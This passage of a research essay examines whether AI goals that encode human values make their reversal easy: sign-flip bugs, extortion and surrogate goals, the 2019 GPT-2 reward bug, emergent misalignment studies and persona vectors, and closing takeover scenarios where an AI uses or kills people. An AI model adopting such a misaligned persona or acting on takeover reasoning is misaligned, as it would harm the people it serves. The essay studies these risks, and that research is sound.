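*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay about language models, applies the same reasoning to the characters these models play. It describes a character as a list of traits with a number attached to each, such as +0.8 for politeness and −0.7 for racism. Defining politeness takes a lot of information, but specifying its sign takes only one bit. Once training or a prompt has specified a polite and honest character, specifying a rude and deceitful counterpart takes only a few more bits. The essay adds that what happens inside a language model probably depends less on Kolmogorov complexity than on the probability the model assigns to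 each character, given the text it was trained on.

None of this shows that training is likely to produce $-V$, because the weights describe how plausible each goal is before any evidence, and training supplies a great deal of evidence. Suppose people compare pairs of outcomes, and each answer agrees with $V$ with probability 0.9. An answer that agrees with $V$ is then nine times as probable if $V$ correctly describes their values as if $-V$ does. Ten such answers favour $V$ by $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Even if $-V$ had started with 1,024 times the weight of $V$, $V$ would end up more than three million times as probable.

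Real training doesn't calculate these weights, but it rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. An AI that openly pursued $-V$ would do the opposite of what its trainers reward. Simplicity alone wouldn't lead to $-V$, since it favours countless trivial goals over both $V$ and $-V$. The inequality shows that once somebody has described $V$, describing its opposite takes very little extra information.

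Armstrong and Mindermann prove a result that might seem to support a stronger conclusion. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour $p(R)$. They define the negative planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$-p(-R) = p(R),$$

so the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour as the original and is about equally complex. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. Or she may prefer coffee and reliably choose the drink she likes less. Neither her behaviour nor simplicity can settle which is true.

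This is a danger for an AI that tries to infer human values just by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it also needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation. A natural one is that people are at least roughly competent at pursuing what they want. But the two pairs behave alike only because the planner is reversed along with the reward. An AI that pursues $-V$ with a competent planner behaves completely differently from one that pursues $V$ with the same planner, so trainers have a chance to notice.

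### A reversed sign

The simplest way to go from maximizing $V$ to minimizing it is a sign error. Tomasik calls this case SignFlip in his near-miss essay on the website Reducing Suffering. In it, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, and people tell it to maximize $V$. Then a cosmic ray hits its memory and changes the goal to $-V$. The AI spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment, death and whatever else people regard as evil, which is the worst reachable outcome by the standard of $V$.

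Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray. He worries slightly more about human mistakes, like the college physics problems where he got everything right except a minus sign. Independent teams could guard against such mistakes by each writing down the goal and comparing the results.

His real-life example comes from the 2016 US presidential election. John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a fake Google security warning, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, replied that it was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account. The reply was wrong by only two letters, and it did great harm that pure gibberish would not have done.

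In SignFlip, the better people describe their values, the worse the result, because the reversed AI has a more exact target. In Tomasik's example, if advocates persuade the AI's makers that insects matter, a reversed AI gains a reason to create astronomical numbers of tormented ants and cockroaches.

The possible loss from a sign flip also depends on how much of the thing being minimized or maximized would exist anyway. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Call the maximum 1, and let $p$ be the probability of a sign flip, which would make an AI told to minimize suffering maximize it instead. The instruction can prevent at most $10^{-6}$ if it works, but adds almost 1 if the sign flips, so its expected effect is harmful if $p$ is greater than about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude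 that concern for suffering is harmful overall. The calculation also leaves out happiness, which gives anyone who values it a much larger gain to weigh against the risk.

These examples assume that only the sign goes wrong, but most errors in a complicated system don't turn it into a competent system with the opposite aim. Reversing the final comparison in a route planner makes it find the slowest route, but an error in the longitude of a single road may make it send drivers into the sea or fail to find a route at all. Similarly, an AI that was penalized for exploring, instead of given a bonus as learning systems often are, would avoid anything new and might never become capable of much.

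The main argument against SignFlip in the online discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is that nearly everything about the AI has to be right except one bit. To reach the minimum, a reversed AI must have an accurate description of human values and be extremely good at optimizing. If the description is wrong, the AI will just use people as fuel and building material. One participant had accidentally trained systems on a reversed objective many times, and they usually failed to learn anything. Even if one did learn, its developers would probably notice while it was still weak and turn it off.

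The same participant makes an exception for an AI that is already highly capable when its developers insert a goal, because a sign error could then redirect its existing abilities. The participant seriously doubts that anyone will build AI this way. Today's language models fall between the two cases. They have no separate goal whose sign could be flipped, but they acquire most of their knowledge from text before developers train their behavior, and a bug at OpenAI did once cause a model to produce fluent text of the kind people had rated worst.

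Others in the discussion are less confident that people would notice. An AI might learn faster than its developers expect, the developers might be negligent, or an error could occur after training, when the AI is already powerful. These possibilities make it unsafe to rely on one check, but the main difficulty for SignFlip remains, which is that so much else has to work.

### Threats against an AI that cares

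The worst outcome can also happen without any malfunction. Suppose an AI cares about people, and another agent threatens to hurt them unless the AI hands over some resources. The AI counts the threatened harm as a loss of 100 and giving up the resources as a loss of 10. It estimates a 0.3 probability that the other agent will carry out the threat if the AI refuses.

| AI | Expected loss from refusing | What it does | Threatener's gain |
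|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about people | $0.3 \times 100 = 30$ | Pays 10 | 10 |
| Indifferent | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| Cares, but everyone knows it never pays | 30 | Refuses | 0 |

The caring AI would pay any amount up to 30. It would pay 10 as long as it gave the threat a probability above 0.1. Threatening the indifferent AI is pointless because it has nothing to lose. Threatening the AI that never pays is also pointless, because the threatener would spend resources on hurting people and get nothing in return.

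People suffer when the AI refuses to give in and the other agent carries out the threat. Suppose the caring AI underestimates the other agent and assigns a probability of only 0.05 to the threat being carried out. The expected loss from refusing is then 5, so the AI refuses, and if the threat was serious, people suffer the full 100. A policy of never giving in carries a similar risk, because it deters only those who know about the policy and believe it. Anyone else may still threaten people and then hurt them.

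A threatener also has a reason to threaten the greatest harm it can. If the harm in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would give up as much as 300. As Yudkowsky observes, an AI that maximizes $V$ thereby identifies the minimum of $V$ as the most effective threat against it.

For the same reason, Sotala and Gloor are wary of using suffering reduction as an AI's fallback goal, a simpler goal that takes over if its main one fails a safety check. If there are several superintelligences, the others could create large amounts of suffering to make this AI do what they want.

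Removing $V$ from the AI would only take away its reason to give in to threats. A threatener could still learn what people dread from people themselves, and might then threaten the AI's human operators instead, since they also care about people. Making the AI indifferent therefore removes only one target for extortion.

### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Yudkowsky's principle of separation from hyperexistential risk addresses both sign flips and threats. Under this principle, designers should keep an AI's design far from that of any AI that would bring about a fate worse than death. Two designs are close if a simple mistake can turn one into the other.

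Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep a powerful AI far from designs that would cause extinction. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is one simple failure away from destroying it, and the best its makers can do is prevent that failure. He compares this to a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17, which is very close in design to one that gives −34. Nobody worries about this, because engineers prevent the errors that would produce the wrong answer. Fates worse than death seem to be a much smaller target than extinction, so he thinks designers can stay far from any design that would lead to them.

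A seemingly obvious approach is to add a decoy to the AI's goal, making it $U = V + W$, where $W$ treats a meaningless event as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular long code written on it. If a cosmic ray reverses $U$, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wants to extort the AI will also threaten to produce the paper.

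In the 100-unit example, tormenting a person uses 1 unit and lowers $V$ by 1. Suppose each unit used to print the paper lowers $W$ by 2. An AI that minimizes $U$ would then use all 100 units on paper, and the total value for people would be 0 instead of −100. This works only if every additional sheet lowers $W$ further. If one sheet were enough to make $W$ as low as possible, the AI would print that sheet and use the rest on torment. The decoy also fails if an error reverses $V$ without reversing $W$. The AI would then maximize $-V + W$ by tormenting people and never printing the paper.

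Yudkowsky's own objection is that $V + W$ is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with this goal would not choose to keep it. An AI that can change its goal or build a successor would realize that nobody would make the paper if the AI's goal didn't mention it, so the easiest way to prevent the paper is to leave $W$ out of the successor's goal.

As a possible repair, he suggests that $W$ could refer to a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep $W$, because a successor without it would let the event happen. Designers would also have to weight $W$ so that the AI spent a little effort on preventing the event without neglecting $V$.

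Whether the repair works depends on how often others would use the decoy. Suppose the event would happen once naturally, and an AI that kept $W$ would prevent it. If keeping $W$ also led extortionists to cause an expected 1,000 such events, the AI would do better to delete $W$ and accept the one natural event. It has a reason to keep $W$ only if it expects the threats to cause less than one event.

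### Surrogate goals

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) arrived at a similar idea, called a surrogate goal, by thinking about threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann published the first account of it in 2017, and Yudkowsky thought of his version independently.

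In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob, who would have threatened to kill her, now threatens to make the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

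In the numerical example, the AI would count the sphere as a loss of 100, the same as harm to people. It would still give up 10 to avoid a threat with probability 0.3, so the surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion or keep resources away from extortionists. It helps only when the AI refuses and the other agent carries out the threat.

Baumann lists several conditions for the idea to work. The sphere must be rare enough that Alice can ignore it in ordinary life. Its badness should grow with its size, or Bob may raise the stakes by threatening her life as well. Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere, but once she does care, she has a reason to hide it from him.

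Threatening the sphere should also be about as attractive to Bob as threatening Alice's life. If it were more attractive, she would face more extortion, and if it were less so, he might ignore the sphere or punish her for adopting the goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this condition is difficult to meet because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

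One of Baumann's variants switches on the surrogate goal only when somebody makes a threat. This keeps the surrogate goal from interfering with ordinary decisions, but it also gives up most of the protection against a sign flip, because without a threat the AI's goal is just $V$, and reversing it gives $-V$.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Baumann doesn't think self-modification is an insurmountable problem. Alice could commit to keeping the new goal, for example by also caring about not changing it. She could also use updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. If the best policy for protecting her life includes treating threats against the sphere as serious, she can follow it without changing what she ultimately wants. This is a plausible answer to Yudkowsky's objection, although Baumann concedes it isn't clear how to implement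 the commitment.

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the interaction would have turned out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken. The players agree on a new game in which every payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$. If both dare, each now gets −2 instead of −9. If both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. If only one dares, that player still gets 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1.

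The new game has the same strategic structure, so the players should make the same choices, but a collision does much less damage. They don't have to agree on what would have happened without the deal. The guarantee depends on players treating games with the same structure alike, and on everyone being able to make binding commitments.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. Its 101 scenarios each contain an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn that money. The models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were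 supposed to give in to both threats equally often.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples and splitting the task into three separate prompts both worked much better, with about equal accuracy. In the three-prompt method, the model first detected a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects, because the model handled everything other than surrogate threats as usual.

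In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the prompts had to include instructions against this. An agent that gives in to anything phrased as a threat treats surrogate threats like ordinary ones, but only because it ignores what is being threatened. The experiments show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless kind, since every threat was part of a fixed scenario.

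### Taking the worst out of the goal

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is never to give an early AI a full description of human values, and especially not the parts that identify things worse than death. The AI he has in mind carries out limited tasks and avoids any large effect on the world unless its operators have approved that kind of effect, so it avoids terrible effects along with all the others. Reversing its goal wouldn't identify any outcome worse than paperclips, because the goal doesn't contain the information needed to find one.

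Early AIs therefore shouldn't have the general goal of learning what people value, since an AI that can work out all of $V$ can also work out its minimum. Learning from examples that people have labelled might be safer. Yudkowsky proposes giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad", so that the AI would learn to avoid both without learning which is worse. He warns that some simple failure might still lead the AI to the true $V$.

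In effect, the shared label puts a floor under the scale. If extinction is worth 0, the AI's goal becomes

$$V_0 = \max(V, 0),$$

which scores every outcome worse than extinction as 0. An AI that minimized $V_0$ would be equally satisfied with an empty universe and a universe full of torment. It might still cause suffering as a by-product, but it would have no reason to seek it. Threatening this AI with torment would be no more effective than threatening it with everyone's death, though a death threat would still work.

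Tomasik considers another goal with a floor of zero, which he calls positive utilitarianism. It counts happiness and ignores suffering, so its minimum is a universe with no happiness, such as an empty one. Switching from classical to negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, would not help, because both have the same minimum. Although positive utilitarianism's minimum is not a hell, adopting it would not protect against MisconfiguredMinds, because its followers would still ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures.

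These floors show that a goal can refer to people, and even reward their happiness, without having a terrible minimum. The argument from $V$ to $-V$ therefore applies to goals that describe both good and bad lives, not to every goal that refers to people.

A floor makes an AI worse at avoiding outcomes below it, even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose utopia is worth +100 and hell −100, and an AI has to choose between two plans.

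- Plan A leads to utopia with probability 0.5 and hell with probability 0.5.
- Plan B leads to utopia with probability 0.45 and extinction with probability 0.55.

Under $V$, plan A is worth 0 and plan B is worth 45. An AI that maximizes $V_0$ counts hell as 0, so it values plan A at 50 and plan B at 45. It therefore chooses plan A, accepting an even chance of hell for a slightly better chance of utopia. Positive utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that a world with ten happy people and nine tormented ones is better than a world with nine happy people and nobody in torment.

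A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's page made the same objection to the shared label, arguing that if the AI were forced to choose between extinction and something worse, it would have no preference between them. The reader added that such an AI would refuse to help a severely ill person who begs to die.

A goal can also avoid a bad minimum if both its maximum and its minimum are excellent outcomes. Baumann reports that Robert Miles asked whether any utility function (a numerical goal like $U$) leads to good outcomes when an AI maximizes it and does not lead to bad ones when an AI minimizes it. Stuart Armstrong proposed one that assigns 1 to an excellent outcome $B_1$, −1 to another excellent outcome $B_2$, and 0 to everything else. Given certain assumptions about which gambles are possible, an AI with this goal will aim for something excellent even if a sign error makes it minimize the function.

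In a variant, the AI is meant to maximize $XG$, where $G$ scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and $X$ is a trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. With the correct sign, the AI sets $X$ to 1 and makes $G$ as large as possible. If a sign error makes it minimize $XG$ instead, it sets $X$ to −1 and still makes $G$ as large as possible.

Both constructions protect against a reversal of the whole goal, but not against a mistake inside the description of the good outcome, such as a reversed sign on the part of $G$ that deals with pain. Armstrong's first version also gives 0 to both hell and extinction, so an AI that could reach neither $B_1$ nor $B_2$ would have no preference between hell and extinction.

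Some current work on language models attempts a more modest separation. A speaker in *Plan B*, a talk about training models to fail less severely, says CLR is particularly interested in keeping spiteful and sadistic goals out of AI systems. This would remove some goals that directly reward harm while leaving the AI able to recognize and avoid harm. However, it wouldn't stop another agent from using the AI's concern for people to extort it.

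Yudkowsky's limited AI avoids the drawback of a floor in a different way. Its operators decide which effects to allow, and it isn't supposed to take large gambles with the future, so it doesn't weigh utopia against hell. This protection lasts only as long as the AI's tasks stay limited and people make the large decisions. An AI that had to choose a future for everyone could not be relied on to avoid outcomes worse than death unless it knew which ones they were.

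## What reversed and distorted training has done in language models

If a description of human values also identifies their opposite, an AI that has learned what people like should sometimes fail by producing what they dislike most, not just nonsense. Researchers can check this in language models, because developers train them on human judgments of good and bad answers. An accident reversed that training in 2019, and researchers have deliberately distorted it many times since 2025.

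### The reward bug of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then adjusted GPT-2 to write text with a high predicted reward.

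Maximizing a reward of this kind with no other constraint ruins the writing. In one test the model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". The team therefore had GPT-2 maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted reward for continuing excerpt $x$ with text $y$, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that text, and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term, called the KL penalty, takes points away from text that the original model would almost never have written, because $\rho$ is tiny for such text. This keeps the output close to ordinary English, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

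Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't write out the algebra. Their account makes sense if the first error reversed the whole of $R$, which would have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text, and the second error turned it back into a penalty. The model would then have been maximizing

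$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

which favours fluent English that people would like as little as possible.

The raters had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reversed model therefore quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested letting any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota's workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

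With the correct sign, the same method produced happy continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The bug reversed this competent system's aim, and the system learned what the worst text was from a rule meant to keep that text out. In the discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the original poster wrote that they had assumed fates worse than death would require something like a "negative miracle", but began to doubt this after reading about the bug.

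The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reversal produced fluent text only because a second error happened to undo part of the damage from the first. The model also learned to write what a particular set of instructions ranked lowest, which is far from the worst outcome by human values. Many people read explicit stories by choice, and if the instructions had singled out bad spelling, the reversed model might have produced misspelled stories.

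### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a kind of reversal that needs no sign error. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said it was willing to kill people in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

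Two comparisons suggest that learning to write code did not cause the misalignment. The team trained one model on the same requests with secure answers, and it showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In the other comparison, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers were nearly the same as the original insecure ones, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model seems to have learned something from the difference between betraying a stranger by slipping a flaw into their program and helping someone by writing the same flaw for a security class. The amount of data also mattered, since training on only 500 distinct examples caused little misalignment.

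A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. The 6 percent figure is fairer, because the team chose the eight questions after seeing that they brought out interesting behaviour. An AI pursuing the opposite of human values would not give acceptable answers most of the time unless it was hiding its aims.

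Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to get money, first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice.

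Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They gave o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, higher scores for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned in many of the tests. Since a score contains far less information than a written example, they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. That would fit the argument that $V$ and $-V$ are close.

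### Traits as directions

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. One can think of the list as a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits correspond to a direction $v$ in that space, in the sense that moving the point along $v$ makes the trait stronger in what the model writes. To steer a model, researchers replace $h$ with

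$$h + \alpha v.$$

Anyone who has found the direction can strengthen the trait with a positive $\alpha$ or weaken it with a negative one.

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) provide a way to find such directions from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between two averages:

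$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Developers can use the vector to watch for a trait during training, or subtract it from the activations if fine-tuning has accidentally introduced the trait.

Wang and colleagues looked for the directions behind emergent misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice. They then steered the model along each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

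The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules by having it play a character. Pushing the original GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned models the other way suppressed their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the models had given any misaligned answers in tests.

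Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways. This showed directly in the written reasoning of some reasoning models, which described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. The search kept returning stories about villains and domination.

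This explanation makes emergent misalignment look less like an inverted goal. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona makes it answer like a comically evil character, and most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction. A villain who recommends robbing a bank isn't seeking the worst possible outcome for humanity. Still, a very capable AI that consistently played a villain could do great harm even if it had no goal behind the role.

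Reversing a direction inside a model doesn't exactly reverse the behavior either. When researchers pushed the misaligned models away from the toxic persona, they measured whether the bad answers went away, not whether the models became exceptionally kind. Another group built vectors for the Big Five personality traits, a standard set in psychology, and extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each trait. Five would have been enough if the two ends were exact opposites inside the model.

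Pushing a model away from a bad trait during training can backfire. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. Steering along a random direction lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating for the push.

### The strongest evidence for closeness

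Nadaf's experiments are the best evidence that the bad character exists before any bad training. He ran a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated subjects and found largely the same small set of directions in each. These directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

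He then fine-tuned the model on bad data, which normally made 27.7 percent of its answers misaligned. When he removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure fell to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to a model that had never seen the bad data made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

These are large effects with good controls, but they come from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

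Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, came closer to testing $-V$ directly by experimenting on reward models. These are the nearest thing in current practice to a written-down $V$, since developers use them to train other models. They took a reward model that preferred sound advice to harmful advice in all 799 test pairs and trained it on 1,000 pairs from a single subject, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The model then preferred the harmful answer in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from seven subjects it had not been trained on. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points out of a hundred, so it had kept most of its abilities.

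They also traced how this happened. A reward model's score for an answer is

$$r = w \cdot h,$$

where $w$ is a fixed direction, and the score is positive if the angle between $w$ and $h$ is less than 90 degrees. In the original model, sound advice was at an average of 77.9 degrees and harmful advice at 92.8, a gap of almost 15 degrees. Training on the reversed pairs closed the gap and then moved harmful advice slightly ahead, by 1.1 to 1.4 degrees. Training the model to prefer politer medical answers, with no harmful advice involved, closed the gap almost as much but left sound advice ahead by 1.2 degrees.

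Good and bad advice were well separated at first, but narrow training of either kind brought them close together. A very small change was then enough to reverse their order. This suggests that the distance between good and bad inside a system depends on its training, and that even harmless training can reduce it.

The reversal was far from a complete $-V$. On pairs built from the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues used, the reversed models preferred the harmful answer only 17 percent of the time after medical training and 37 percent after financial training. Their accuracy on a general safety test fell by 7 to 11 points but stayed above 85 percent. The models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which is narrower than preferring harm. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model on the reversed scores, so they haven't shown that the damage would spread.

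### How often it happens

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) contains the strongest result on the other side. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o, then ran the experiment twice on each of 12 open models of very different sizes, comparing a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned both times. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping the training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the intended skill.

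The two models were the only ones in the set that had more than 200 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions, and misalignment increased with size across the set ($r = 0.67$). When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent it without giving up much of the training. That result is partly due to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about people's safety. But if the trend with size continues, the low rate among small models is weak evidence about the powerful AI that the structural claim concerns.

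Other work from 2026 casts doubt on the measurements. In the model Nadaf used, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. This reverses the original comparison, although Nadaf found the expected difference in the first step of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual method doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

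The evidence on reversing the damage is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely. If that holds generally, the short distance between good and bad conduct makes models easier to repair as well as easier to damage. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in another model, after about 40 examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

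### Whether learning good values makes the opposite easier to reach

Most of these experiments show that bad conduct is easy to produce in a system that has learned about people. The structural claim holds only if learning what people value is part of the reason, and the available comparisons give conflicting results on this.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment became worse after training on insecure code ($r = -0.60$), even after allowing for model size. We would expect this if the structural claim were true. But a model that starts with a high score can drop further, and Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the pattern may reflect how sensitive these models are to fine-tuning of any kind.

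Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using versions of the same models that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. These versions became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones after fine-tuning on bad advice, but substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones after reinforcement learning. There was therefore no sign that safety training made misalignment easier to produce, and it seems to have protected the models during reinforcement learning. The misaligned persona probably came from the pretraining text, which was the same for every version.

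A model's knowledge of bad conduct can also help developers prevent it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text without intervention. They also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which let the researchers steer them away from it with less damage to their other abilities. After steering, they were less toxic than steered models trained only on clean text, at least up to a point. This counts against removing everything terrible from an AI's knowledge. However, these models had only a billion parameters, and Yudkowsky's proposal concerns a superintelligence that might turn such knowledge into a goal.

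A better test would give the same reversed training to models that are equally capable but differ in how accurately they predict what people value, then measure how bad the results were for people. The structural claim implies that the harm should increase with accuracy. If it stayed the same or fell, premise 2 could still be true of an ideal optimizer, but the claim would lose much of its support from real systems. The claim would also lose support if larger models increasingly responded to reversed training with gibberish or harmless oddities.

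Testing premise 4 would require a system whose training never singled out people. If an error made such a system produce outcomes as precisely bad for people as the reversed GPT-2's text was for its raters, the worst outcomes would not depend on goals that refer to us. No language model would work for this test, because all of them learn from text that people wrote.

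## Whether an indifferent AI leaves people and suffering out

Premise 1 claims both that an indifferent optimizer removes or ignores people and that its future contains little that is good or bad for minds like ours. If an AI killed everyone on Earth and then built robots that feel pain, the first claim would be true but the second false.

Indifference alone doesn't establish either claim, because an AI can have instrumental reasons to keep or make things that its final goal never mentions. A person adds nothing to a paperclip maximizer's score just by existing, but a person who works in a paperclip factory adds paperclips. Let $g(s)$ be the number of extra paperclips the AI gets from a person in state $s$, and $c(s)$ the resources that person uses up. The AI keeps people as a means as long as

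$$\frac{g(s)}{c(s)} > a,$$

where $a$ is the number of paperclips it could get per unit by using the resources in the best other way, for example on robots. Better technology raises $a$, while people go on needing about as much food and space as before. Most reasons of this kind therefore run out eventually.

### Reasons to keep people

The most immediate reason is that an AI that took over today would need human workers to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly an economy could stop needing them if AI could do all human cognitive work but invented no new technology. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks by working around the clock. But hardly any factories for such robots exist yet. Binder expects production to go from almost nothing to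 tens of millions of robots within a few years, and factories might employ more people in the meantime. After that, industry could double its output about every year without human workers.

Binder is writing about an economy that people still own. If his figures also hold after a takeover, an AI would probably need human labour for years rather than decades, and perhaps for less time if it could invent better machines. During that time, it would have a reason to give workers the food, shelter and medicine that kept them productive, but it would have the same reason to make them comfortable only if comfort made them work better.

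In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Allies whose goodwill mattered would probably live better than forced labourers. But an AI that isn't yet secure has more reason to kill people who might resist. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't wipe humanity out, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of all people on average.

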